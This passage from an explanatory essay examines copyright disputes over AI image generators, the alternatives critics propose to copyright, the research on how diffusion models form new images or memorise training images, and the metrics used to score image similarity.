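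The judge in the artists' case against Stability AI reasoned in much the same way in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). He called it "simply not plausible" that all the outputs were derivative works, and doubted that the claim could survive unless the artists alleged substantial similarity. In one precedent cited in the order, the sports company K2 had made collages for its advertisements by altering a photographer's pictures and combining them with other material. The collages counted as derivative works, but the photographs were still recognisable in them. So even if Stable Diffusion were a collage tool, the artists would probably have to recognise some of their own work in its images.

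The judge let Andersen go ahead with a separate claim that Stability AI had copied her pictures to train the model. Comparing the model's outputs with her pictures can't settle that claim.

Whitford's *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (2026) reports that US judges were still requiring substantial similarity in May 2026. The freelance artist Robert Santora accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers that mimicked his covers for the novelist Sandra Brown. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the judge dismissed the claims because Santora had not shown substantial similarity. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel points out in *Romancing the AI* that romance covers tend to share dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold type. Once a court filters out these stock elements, little may be left to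 compare. The test can also favour the person suing. Law360 reports that in the authors' case against OpenAI, the judge found that a reasonable jury could consider some ChatGPT outputs substantially similar to the authors' books.

Comparing two pictures isn't always enough, however, to tell whether one was copied from the other. Suppose two models produce the same three-legged chair, but only one was trained on photographs of the Ant. That model's chair may be a copy, while the other model's is a coincidence, which copyright allows. Judging copying one image at a time therefore still requires some facts about training, though far fewer than a general theory of how models create would.

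Judging copying one image at a time also requires a reliable way to compare images, and US law may not have one. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, calls the substantial similarity test "notoriously erratic" and says judges find it especially hard to apply to images. He also thinks the slogan that nobody can copyright style is probably wrong, because some of what people call style is protected expression. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, says generative AI strains both the similarity test and the line between idea and expression, partly because people's creativity will increasingly lie in asking for the right thing instead of making it. These problems affect human art too, but a generator produces many more borderline cases.

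### Why copyright may be the wrong tool

Judging images one at a time does not help an illustrator whose work was used to train a model that never reproduces it. Mantegna accepts that this illustrator has a real grievance, and writes that AI systems threaten creative workers by "unethically appropriating their work". But unethical conduct can still be legal, and she argues that copyright would be a poor way to secure pay, consent or credit even if artists won in court.

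The pay would go to the copyright owners, such as the clients who own many of Mengert's pictures. Mantegna borrows a comparison from Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow's book *Chokepoint Capitalism*, in which giving creators more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money, because the bullies will take that too. As evidence, EFF cites the music business, where Google reportedly paid one record label more than $400 million and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% stake, but labels often fail to pass such money on to musicians.

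Consent would depend on the same unequal contracts. A game studio could require artists to let it train a model on their drawings as a condition of the job, and an artist who needed the job would sign. Mantegna notes that confidentiality agreements already stop some creative workers from putting their work in a portfolio. A right to opt out may also come too late if a company has already trained its model.

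Mantegna writes that if all 5.85 billion entries in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion earned a share of the credit for every output, it would be as though everyone alive in 1999 had a claim on each image. She considers it nearly impossible to measure which pictures contributed most.

This is a good argument against tracing influence, but payment doesn't have to depend on tracing. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) describes a settlement in which the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $3,100 a title, regardless of how much each book contributed to its models. That case concerned pirated books, and payments for pictures would be much smaller. The same $1.5 billion divided among two billion training pictures would be 75 cents each, or about $150 for the 200 works that Andersen says Stability AI copied.

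Mantegna also expects that stretching copyright would harm artists. If the legal status of AI images stays doubtful, one generated character could delay the release of a whole video game. Some game publishers have already banned generative AI, and she worries that individual artists may have to prove they didn't use it, which is nearly impossible. A ruling that narrowed fair use to restrain Midjourney could also apply to people who make collages by hand. And if good training data became expensive, developers might switch to cheaper data that made their models more biased.

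One of her arguments is weaker. She objects that copyright would reward illustrators but not the low-paid workers who label training data and screen out disturbing material, although models need both groups. That is a reason to pay those workers properly, and it doesn't count against paying illustrators.

Craig (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The AI-Copyright Trap*. One mistake she describes is assuming that if something has value, somebody must have a property right in it. Her point challenges Goetze's argument about labour. Developers clearly get value from illustrators' pictures, but showing that illustrators own that value requires a further argument, such as the one Goetze takes from Locke.

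Mantegna's case depends partly on whether artists are asking to stretch the law. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for copyright owners, argued in a brief against OpenAI that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists and that courts should count harm to it. If training without a licence is already infringement, the artists are only enforcing existing law, and several of Mantegna's warnings lose their force. Her points about contracts and bargaining power would still hold.

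### What they would use instead

Mantegna prefers labour law, data protection, consumer law and human rights law. She also mentions taxes, culture funds and a universal basic income as ways to share the money, but leaves the details to later work. EFF wants stronger protection for workers, privacy laws and antitrust enforcement. It argues in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) that more copyright has never stopped automation.

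In *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* (Issues in Science and Technology), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz look to the collective bargaining agreements of film writers, actors and directors, many of whom own no copyrights. This is the most practical of the proposals, because such agreements already exist. But bargaining works best for people who share an employer, so it would do little for freelance illustrators, and few of the artists in the workplace survey belonged to a union. Copyright is an imperfect remedy, but artists who give up on it will have nothing to replace it until somebody works out the alternatives in detail.

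### Objections and replies

A designer can't search billions of pictures every time a generator produces a chair. At one second per comparison, a person would need 63 years to check one output against two billion pictures. Software is much faster, but Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* notes that even sophisticated search tools miss infringement. Many companies also don't publish their training sets.

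The usual reply is that a designer with a pencil can't search every chair ever made either. Someone who generates four hundred chairs and manufactures one also has to check only that one. This reduces the number of checks, but the designer could still unknowingly copy a chair they have never seen. Some large AI companies promise to cover their customers' copyright liability, which would help in that case. Mantegna worries that small companies can't afford to make the same promise.

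The number of outputs causes another problem. If one output in 100,000 is a near-copy, a service that makes ten million images a day would produce a hundred near-copies, though any one user would hardly ever see one. That is a reason to test the whole generating process as well as single images.

The volume of AI output can also cause harm, even when none of it is a copy. Crawford and Schultz observe that copyright suits typically concern a single work and a single copy, while AI systems take in and put out billions. The "market dilution" theory mentioned earlier would cover harm from volume, but Law360's *IP Notebook* describes the theory as unsettled.

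Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms. Mengert's situation shows why. If a company removed all her pictures from a general image generator's training set, the generator would compete with her almost as well as before, so her loss doesn't come from the use of her pictures in particular. The Authors Alliance, a group that supports fair use, objects that the rule would spread to other technologies. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes its brief: "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Both are reasonable objections to using copyright, but they don't make the harm any smaller, so someone who accepts them has more reason to want the other remedies soon.

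Case-by-case judgement also puts much of the burden on the person copied. An illustrator has to find the copy, which might be on packaging in another country, and then pay for a lawsuit. Mantegna cites an estimate that a US copyright case costs $278,000 on average from the pre-trial stage through appeal. At the time, a full-time author earned about $17,500 a year from writing, so a case would take about sixteen years' income. Mantegna describes a "litigation treadmill" on which an artist wins against one company and then finds that new models have appeared. The United States has had a small-claims tribunal for copyright since 2022, but defendants can refuse to take part.

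Mantegna wants courts to decide case by case whether an output is a copy, yet she faults copyright because such decisions are expensive and uncertain. The two views are compatible if comparing images only decides what counts as a copy, and some other scheme compensates artists for the use of their work in training. But an illustrator whose picture a model has reproduced would still need an affordable way to go to court. A class action can spread the cost, as it did for the writers who sued Anthropic, but it works best when everyone has the same complaint. Copied outputs differ from artist to artist, so each would need its own comparison.

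### The three positions compared

The critics' column separates the strong claim of re-synthesis from the complaint about labour.

| Question | Generators recombine human work | Generators learn general concepts | Judge one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a model make an image outside its training set? | Strong claim: from pieces of particular pictures. Labour complaint: it doesn't matter | From general concepts, so most parts match no particular picture | Either is possible; the mechanism matters only as evidence of copying |
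| What must a measure of similarity do? | Detect borrowed parts and styles as well as whole pictures | Ignore what all chairs have in common | Compare one output with one earlier work |
| How often do training images reappear? | Strong claim: often, at least in pieces. Labour complaint: no prediction | Rarely, and mainly when the training set has duplicates | Sometimes; a low rate doesn't clear any particular image |
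| What about characters, products and styles? | All can be wrongly taken, including style | Famous designs may reappear; styles are free to use | A character or product may fail the test; style alone usually passes |
| When is an output legally a copy? | Strong claim: always, because it derives from the training images | Only when it reproduces protected expression | When it takes enough protected expression from a work that can be linked to it |
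| Is the model a copy, and is training lawful? | The model contains copies, and training needs permission | The model is not an archive, and training is generally fair use | Comparing outputs can't decide this |
| Would preventing close reproduction end the dispute? | No, the labour complaint would remain | Largely, since close reproduction is a defect | It would end most copying claims, but not the need for other remedies |

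## How a diffusion model produces images that are not in its training set

A diffusion model is trained to estimate noise as accurately as possible on its training set, and a model that did this perfectly could output only training images. It can therefore produce a new image only by falling short of this objective, and how it falls short bears on whether the image is a recombination of training images.

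### Why a perfect model would only copy

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 photographs of chairs. The best way to estimate the noise in a noisy picture is to work out which of those photographs the noise could have been added to. When the picture is almost all noise, it could have been any of them, so the best estimate averages over all of them. Once an outline is visible, only a few photographs fit.

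Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, write this perfect solution as a formula. It gives the score, which is the direction in which to change each pixel so that the picture becomes more probable. The score carries the same information as the noise estimate, with the sign reversed and the scale changed. In simplified notation:

score(x) = 1/(1 − a) × Σᵢ wᵢ (√a yᵢ − x)

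wᵢ = exp(−‖x − √a yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √a yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

- x is the unfinished picture, as a list of pixel values.
- yᵢ is training image number i, and Σ adds up over all the training images.
- a is the share of the original picture that survives the noise. It is close to 0 when generation starts and reaches 1 when it ends, so √a yᵢ is a faded version of the training image and 1 − a is the amount of noise.
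- wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of training image i. It depends on the distance ‖x − √a yᵢ‖ between the two, and all the weights add up to 1.

Each training image pulls the picture towards itself, and those with more weight pull harder. As the picture moves closer to one training image, that image's weight increases, which pulls the picture closer still.

An invented example with two one-pixel training images, black (−1) and white (+1), shows how fast this happens. Suppose the unfinished pixel is at 0.3, slightly nearer to white. Even if it stays there, white's share of the weight rises from 55% when a is 0.1 to 70% when a is 0.5 and 99.7% when a is 0.9. In a real picture, the differences add up over thousands of pixels, so one training image gets nearly all the weight much sooner. The process then ends at exactly that image, and different starting noise only changes which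 image it is.

Butterick's description of a program that runs the noise backwards to recover a stored picture would fit this perfect model quite well. Real models mostly don't behave this way, so something must keep them from reaching the perfect solution.

### Patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli, who work in applied physics at Stanford, looked for the answer in the design of the network. They studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by passing the same small filters over every part of it. This imposes two restrictions:

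- Locality: the estimate for a pixel depends only on a window of pixels around it.
- Translation equivariance: if the picture shifts, the estimates shift with it. The network has no information about where in the picture a window lies, apart from clues near the border.

A network with these restrictions can't compute the weights in the formula, because they depend on the whole picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best formula it can compute instead, which is similar but gives each pixel its own set of weights. These weights depend on how closely the window around the pixel matches each patch of the same size in the training set, from any image and any position. One corner of the picture can therefore move towards a patch from one training image while the opposite corner moves towards a patch from another.

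With equivariance alone, the formula produces only training images shifted up, down or sideways. With locality alone, patches can come from different images but have to stay in their original positions. With both, a patch from any training image can appear anywhere.

Kamb and Ganguli also proved that every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the generated pixel's surroundings. They call this a "locally consistent patch mosaic".

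The simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. A perfect model could output only those two. With windows of three by three pixels, every training patch is also all black or all white, so each pixel in the finished picture must be black or white and share its colour with most of the nine pixels in its window. A lone white pixel in a black area breaks this rule, because eight of the nine are black. Vertical stripes two pixels wide follow it, because at least six of the nine pixels in every window have the centre pixel's colour. A picture 32 pixels wide fits 16 such stripes (treating its left and right edges as joined). Colouring each stripe black or white gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pictures, of which only two are in the training set. The rule also allows patterns other than stripes.

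Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, trained a small convolutional network on the same two images. They found that agreement between distant pixels spreads gradually, much as it would by random motion. One side of a picture can therefore turn black before it has influenced the other side.

### How well the theory predicts real outputs

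Kamb and Ganguli's system is a set of equations rather than a trained model (Quanta Magazine, 2025), so the theory can be tested picture by picture. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the equations and to networks trained on handwritten digits, items of clothing, small colour photographs or celebrity faces, then compared the results using r², which is 1 when two pictures match perfectly. The median r² for the best-fitting network on each training set was between 0.94 and 0.96. Other combinations of network and training set were mostly around 0.9. Kamb and Ganguli had to adjust only the size of the window to fit the trained networks. The window shrinks during generation to less than about five pixels across.

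The equations also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. Late in generation, a window is too small to include all the sleeves, so another sleeve can form regardless of how many there already are. The nine-fingered hand that Brooks showed the Senate may have a similar cause, which would be evidence that generators recombine small parts.

For one of the two network designs, the version of the theory with locality alone predicted the generated faces better, probably because eyes and mouths always appear in about the same place in that training set. Catalogue photographs of chairs also have a standard layout, so a model trained on them might take each patch from the same position in the training images.

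The fit is weaker for models with attention, a mechanism in many image generators that lets each part of a picture draw on every other part. Kamb and Ganguli compared their equations with the outputs of one such model on 100 images and got a median r² of 0.77. The formula for the perfect model, which can only copy, got 0.48 on the same images. Since even those copies scored 0.48, r² seems to depend heavily on similar areas of light and dark, and two images with a score of 0.77 could still differ greatly in what they show. Most often, the trained model produced a recognisable object where the equations gave a similar but less coherent mosaic.

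Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, tested what attention adds. They made 2,048 pictures of four by four pixels, in which the colours came in pairs. The pairs differed between pictures but stayed the same within each one. A network without attention kept its pairs consistent in 10.88% of its outputs, compared with 64.03% for a network with attention and 5.38% by chance. Attention thus helps keep distant patches of an image consistent, which is necessary for a chair's legs to match.

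The theory has also been tested only on small models, with pictures about 32 pixels across and no text prompts. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (November 2026) extends it to diffusion models that work with discrete units, but leaves models with attention to future work. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) asked whether each part of an image depends on only a few parts of the prompt. Among models trained on simple scenes of geometric objects, only those with this property could draw more objects than any training picture contained. Enforcing the property in a model that had failed fixed the problem. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley found that pixels depended mainly on their neighbours. Dependence on only a few parts of the prompt was mostly absent at the pixel level, although there was evidence of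 it in the model's internal features.

Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the training pictures, in which nearby pixels tend to be alike. A simple linear filter with no convolutional design shows similar locality. When the researchers made imperceptible changes to the training pictures, the networks began to rely on distant pixels. If this explanation is right, generators without a convolutional design may still work with patches.

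Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, reply that the pictures can't be the whole explanation. They trained several slightly different convolutional networks on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started each from the same noise. The usual design, which shrinks the picture three times, produced fairly realistic faces that matched no training image. A version that shrank it four times, so that each window covered more of the face, mostly copied the training set. A version that shrank it twice produced badly distorted faces. Whether the model copied therefore depended on how many times the network shrank the picture, which makes it harder to defend a general claim that diffusion models copy or that they create.

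### Why a patch mosaic is not a collage

The theory supports the critics on one point. Butterick's claim that all the visual information in a generator comes from its training images is almost literally true of these small convolutional models, because every pixel value in a new picture comes from the training set and only the arrangement is new.

A patch mosaic differs from a collage, whose pieces a viewer could cut out and recognise. Each pixel in the mosaic has its own patch, the patches overlap, and only the central pixel of each is copied exactly. By the end of generation, a patch is under five pixels across. It might show part of the edge between a wooden leg and a white wall, and thousands of photographs contain nearly the same detail. If the developer removed the photograph with the closest patch, another would contain one almost as close. Re-synthesis in the strong sense, with the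 back from one chair and the legs from another, would need much larger pieces. The theory better fits the intermediate sense, in which models repeat known patterns that nobody can trace to a single object.

A model could still copy larger pieces of a training image. The windows are bigger early on, when the layout forms, so a picture's overall arrangement could follow one training image even if its details don't. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture, where each cell represents eight by eight pixels. If its windows also shrank to five cells across, each would cover 40 by 40 pixels, enough for a small logo on a shoe. Kamb and Ganguli didn't test models that work on compressed pictures.

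### Two training times

Developers also stop training long before a model gets near the perfect solution. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale celebrity faces, each 32 pixels square, and regularly checked the quality of the outputs and how many were copies. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

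With the main network, the model began to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. It began to copy training images after about 300 steps per image, which would be about 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000 faces and about three million for a set of 10,000. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 333 faces would begin to copy before it could generate good ones.

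The likely reason is that networks learn smooth patterns first, and these are nearly the same whichever faces are in the training set. The perfect score also changes sharply close to each training image, and a network takes much longer to learn these changes.

Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every step, so that all the models had seen each image equally often. Larger sets still delayed copying, so the delay does not arise only because the model sees each image less often. Wider networks reached both points sooner, and when the training set was large enough for the size of the network, copying never set in.

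In an example with invented numbers, a furniture company trains a model from scratch on photographs of chairs. The model starts making good pictures at step 50,000 and near-copies of the photographs once training reaches 100 steps per photograph.

| Photographs | Good pictures from step | Near-copies from step | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50,000 | 40,000 | No good moment |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | Between 50,000 and 200,000 |
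| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | Between 50,000 and 1,000,000 |

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same pattern in a model with about half a billion weights, which they trained on 2,048 to 16,384 small colour photographs. By the end of training, the share of outputs that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set at the point where memorisation began, none of the outputs were copies. As before, the time at which copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of pictures, and the same was true when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion.

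At one byte per colour value, the 16,384 photographs take up about 50 million bytes, while the model's half a billion weights take up two billion bytes at four bytes each. The model had room for its whole training set about 40 times over, yet at the right point in training it produced only new pictures. Defenders of image models therefore don't need to show that a model is too small to store its training set, but a model with enough room will start copying if training goes on long enough.

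If copying starts after 300 training steps per image, it would start after about 145 billion steps for the roughly 485 million pictures in Stable Diffusion's first training stage. CompVis stopped that stage after 237,000 steps. The rate is surely different for a larger model with other settings, but it would have to be about 600,000 times lower for copying to start during that stage. This is a reason to expect few copies of ordinary pictures, but not of pictures that appear many times in the training set. Fine-tuning on a small set is much riskier. Kalu used 32 of Mengert's illustrations, which would leave very little time, if any, between learning her style and copying her pictures.

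Favero and colleagues also did an experiment that gives the defenders some of their best evidence. They trained two models on 2,048 celebrity faces each, with no picture in common. Before memorisation began, the two models turned the same starting noise into nearly identical faces. Later the faces diverged, and each model's outputs looked more like its own training images. The early faces can't have depended on any particular photograph, because the other model made almost the same face without it.

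The early outputs could still depend on particular designs. If both halves of a training set contained photographs of the Ant chair, two models, each trained on one half, could produce the same chair because both had learned the Ant.

### Combinations left out of training

An image of an astronaut on a pig may have been in Stable Diffusion's training set. Researchers avoid this uncertainty by training models from scratch and deliberately leaving some combinations out of the training data.

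In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), Farid, Sahay and colleagues did this with celebrity faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. Each attribute had two options, making eight combinations, and they trained the models on only four. A diffusion model whose training set included unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men generated a convincing unsmiling blond man. MaskGIT, which predicts tokens instead of removing noise, produced a badly distorted face. By changing one feature of the models at a time, they traced most of the difference to whether a model predicts continuous values or picks from a fixed list of tokens.

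The image of a blond man can't be a near-copy of a training image, because the training set contained no blond men. Critics can still call it a recombination of hair and face, but the model did more than paste the two together. It had to fit blond hair to a man's head without any training examples of that combination.

But the labels in this experiment were unusually good. In a simpler set of coloured shapes, dropping each label 10% of the time during training usually made some of the new combinations fail. Ordinary captions leave out far more. "Oak chair by a window" doesn't mention the shape of the back or the number of legs. Farid and colleagues accept that their method can't easily extend to models trained on web pictures, where nobody has a full list of what varies.

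In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for reusable parts inside trained models. They used coloured digits and celebrity faces, with some combinations held out of training. Given one picture of a held-out combination, their method found simpler patterns in what the model had learned and combined them to generate more pictures of that kind. This worked better than using the nearest combination from training. The result suggests the models had stored reusable parts as well as whole combinations, though the method needed an example picture to find the parts.

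Models do much worse when a request goes beyond the range of the training set. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained a model on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels. It drew unseen sizes within that range correctly 96.8% of the time, but sizes outside it only 51.5%. From 27 pixels upwards, fewer than half of its circles were close enough to the requested size to count as correct. A model trained on pictures of two to seven circles drew the right number about half the time when asked for other numbers. More training images didn't help. The circles were usually closer to the requested size than any in the training set, so these failures are mostly not copying. But they suggest that the models learned something narrower than the general concept of size.

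Diffusion models also have difficulty arranging several objects. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers held more combinations out of training, and that it fell most for spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another.

For ordinary combinations, variety in the training set mattered more than its size. Sethi and colleagues trained each model on about 15,000 images of coloured shapes and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. When a shape appeared in two colours on average, the models drew it correctly in a new colour about 40% of the time. With four colours the figure was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%.

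If large generators work the same way, they are most likely to repeat distinctive designs. Oak appears in training images of hundreds of kinds of chair, so a model can learn it as a material that goes with any of them. But the narrow waist of the Ant chair's back nearly always appears with the same thin legs and curved plywood, so a model has little chance to learn these features separately. A prompt that brings up one may well bring up the others.

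## How the similarity of two images is measured

Researchers use software to score the similarity of two images, for example to find out whether a generated chair repeats the Ant or a generated face copies one in the training set. Several such scores exist, and they often disagree because each measures a different kind of resemblance.

### Pixel distance

The simplest score compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Nasr and colleagues used this formula in their search for near-copies:

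distance(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

- aᵢ and bᵢ are the colour values at the same place in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- d is the number of values, which is 786,432 for a colour picture 512 pixels square. Dividing by d keeps the distance between 0 and 1 for pictures of any size.

An output counted as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training image. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

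Plain backgrounds cause false matches. Suppose two catalogue pictures have the same grey background, and one shows a red shoe where the other shows a blue lamp, in the same 5% of the picture. If the pixel values there differ by 0.5 and the rest are identical, the distance is √(0.05 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.11, which is low enough to count as a copy. To avoid this, when Nasr and colleagues compared generated pictures with one another, they cut each picture into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between any two tiles in the same position. If the shoe and the lamp fit inside one tile, they fill 80% of it, and the distance rises to about 0.45.

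Blue skies caused a similar problem in their tests on small photographs. One generated picture was 0.06 from its nearest training image but wasn't a copy, because many other pictures of blue sky were just as close. Another was 0.07 away and was a copy, since almost all the other training images were more than 0.2 away. No single threshold could catch the copy without also catching the sky. Nasr and colleagues switched to a relative distance:

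relative distance = distance to the training image ÷ (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest training images)

This gives about 2 for the sky and about 0.7 for the copy, if the copy's neighbours average 0.2. Bonnaire and colleagues used the same principle for generated faces, comparing the nearest training image with the second nearest.

Pixel distance also misses many copies. If a generator mirrors a photograph of a chair or moves the chair slightly to the left, the pixels no longer line up and the distance rises sharply. Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got an entirely recognisable one, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away.

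### Comparing features

Other measures use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and then compare the lists. The usual comparison multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. With suitable scaling, identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, tested ten networks for this purpose, including the first three below.

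- SSCD is a copy detector. Its developers trained it on heavily altered versions of pictures, so that a cropped or recoloured copy still matches the original. It can give high scores to pictures that merely share a simple texture, as *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports.
- CLIP learned from pictures with captions, so its features mostly reflect what a picture shows and its general look. *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025) found that turning a picture on its side hardly changes the score.
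- DINO learned general visual features from pictures without captions or labels. For one generated picture of a woman in a dress, SSCD's ten best matches were all duplicates of a single training image, while DINO found a wider range of similar pictures.
- LPIPS is a perceptual distance, meant to follow human vision. It compares how the layers of a network respond at each point in the two pictures, and a higher score means less alike. Blur and noise raise it even when the composition is the same.

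### The car and the tree

Suppose a generated picture contains a car taken from one training image and a tree taken from another. This would be re-synthesis in the strong sense, so a good measure ought to report both borrowings. Somepalli and colleagues point out that an ordinary distance can't do this, because it obeys the triangle inequality:

distance(car photo, tree photo) ≤ distance(generated, car photo) + distance(generated, tree photo)

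Suppose a generated picture borrows from two photographs that have nothing in common and are 1.0 apart, and a researcher counts anything within 0.3 as copied. The picture can't be within 0.3 of both photographs, because they would then be at most 0.6 apart. The researcher will therefore count at most one of the two borrowings as copied, and neither if the picture is halfway between the photographs, 0.5 from each.

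Somepalli and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each list of features into chunks, comparing the chunks in matching positions and keeping only the highest score. In a simplified example with two chunks, the car photo has a car on the left and a wall on the right, and the tree photo has a field on the left and a tree on the right.

| Pair | Left | Right | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
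| Generated picture and car photo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Generated picture and tree photo | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Car photo and tree photo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the highest score, both borrowings count in full and the two photographs still count as unrelated. But a single matching chunk is enough for a high score, so a shared patch of plain sky could also produce one.

Somepalli and colleagues then tested how well each method finds the right match in a collection. The figures below run from 0 to 100, and a higher figure means the right matches come nearer the top of the search results.

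| What the search had to find | SSCD | CLIP | DINO, chunk by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same toy or product in a new place | 53.5 | 73.2 | 50.1 |
| An object or background cut out, altered and pasted into another picture | 67.0 | 20.4 | 46.4 |
| A small patch of a picture with a new scene generated around it | 96.1 | 8.8 | 95.9 |

The first row probably matters most to a designer, since a generated Ant chair is likely to stand in a room that no training image shows. CLIP does best on that row but is by far the worst at finding pasted pieces. A study may therefore miss many repeated designs if it uses only SSCD, or miss collages if it uses only CLIP.

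### Thresholds and human judgement

Someone has to choose the similarity score above which an image counts as a copy. Somepalli and colleagues looked for copying among Stable Diffusion outputs with SSCD scores above 0.5, but required 0.95 before calling two training images duplicates. They write that the level needed for "replication" is subjective. In their test of a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, no score exceeded 0.65. Even the highest-scoring pictures weren't exact copies, but showed things like theatre curtains and bananas, which look much alike anyway.

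Researchers also have to choose how to summarize thousands of similarity scores. *FPAN* (2025) uses a common "replication score", which finds each output's closest match in the training set and reports the similarity score that 95% of outputs fall below. The paper describes this as capturing worst-case copying, but the figure could be low even if 400 of 10,000 outputs were exact copies, because it doesn't depend on how high the top 500 scores are.

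Partial copies are especially hard to score. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) made test pairs in which one picture contained all, half, a quarter or none of the other. SSCD's scores varied much more for the half and quarter copies than for the full copies and unrelated pairs. The same was true of PDF-Embedding's scores, which predict how alike people would find two pictures.

Studies that compare these scores with people's judgements find only moderate agreement. In *CLPIPS* (2026), people ranked generated images by similarity, and the correlation between their rankings and those of LPIPS was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adjusting LPIPS to fit human rankings raised this to 0.52. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.60 between a CLIP-based score and human ratings. People don't fully agree with each other either. In *Does CLIP perceive art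 the same way we do?* (2025), people rated how well pictures fitted a prompt, and the correlation between different people was about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 between CLIP and people. How well a picture fits a prompt is a different question from how alike two pictures are, and both differ from whether one picture copies another.

### Testing a whole generator

All the measures so far compare two pictures at a time. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this can't show what a generator usually does, because it can produce an unlimited number of pictures. They compare a whole group of machine-made pictures with a whole group of human ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

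MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(machine, machine) − 2 × average k(human, machine)

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²)

- z and z′ are the features of two different pictures.
- k is their similarity, which is 1 if the features are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart.
- σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Mukherjee and Chang use the median distance between the pictures.

Suppose the pictures within each group have an average similarity of 0.6. If human and machine pictures are also 0.6 similar to each other, the difference between the groups is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If they are only 0.2 similar, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the program shuffles the labels "human" and "machine" 500 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

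Mukherjee and Chang compared 250 human paintings in each of ten styles with equal numbers of pictures by Stable Diffusion and by Latent Diffusion, an earlier model from CompVis. People can tell the generated pictures in this collection from human art only about 58% of the time, but the test showed a clear difference in every style. It showed no significant difference between two halves of a set of pictures from the same source. With CLIP features, the average MMD² between human and Stable Diffusion pictures was 0.837, compared with 0.027 between human Impressionist and Realist paintings and 0.859 between Art Nouveau and Japanese ukiyo-e prints.

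They also compared 200 of Monet's water-lily paintings with 200 imitations from each of five models. MMD², which is higher when two sets of images differ more, rose from 0.181 for Latent Diffusion to 0.545 for FLUX, a model from 2024. As a group, the newer models' imitations were less like Monet's paintings.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the models mostly don't regurgitate their training images. The test is evidence against the claim that a generator outputs a random sample of human paintings, but hardly anyone claims this. It provides little evidence against re-synthesis, because collages cut from human paintings would also differ, as a group, from whole paintings, and viewers might still take a skilful one for a human work. Pictures can also differ from human art without being original. For example, some of the Latent Diffusion pictures have the words "Renaissance Art Style" written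 in them, and the newer models tend to produce pictures that look like photographs.

The test also used human art as a stand-in for the real training images. The size of the result depends heavily on the method. In a later comparison in the same paper, human and Stable Diffusion pictures were only 0.235 apart when measured with CLIP features, and 0.047 apart when measured in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with.

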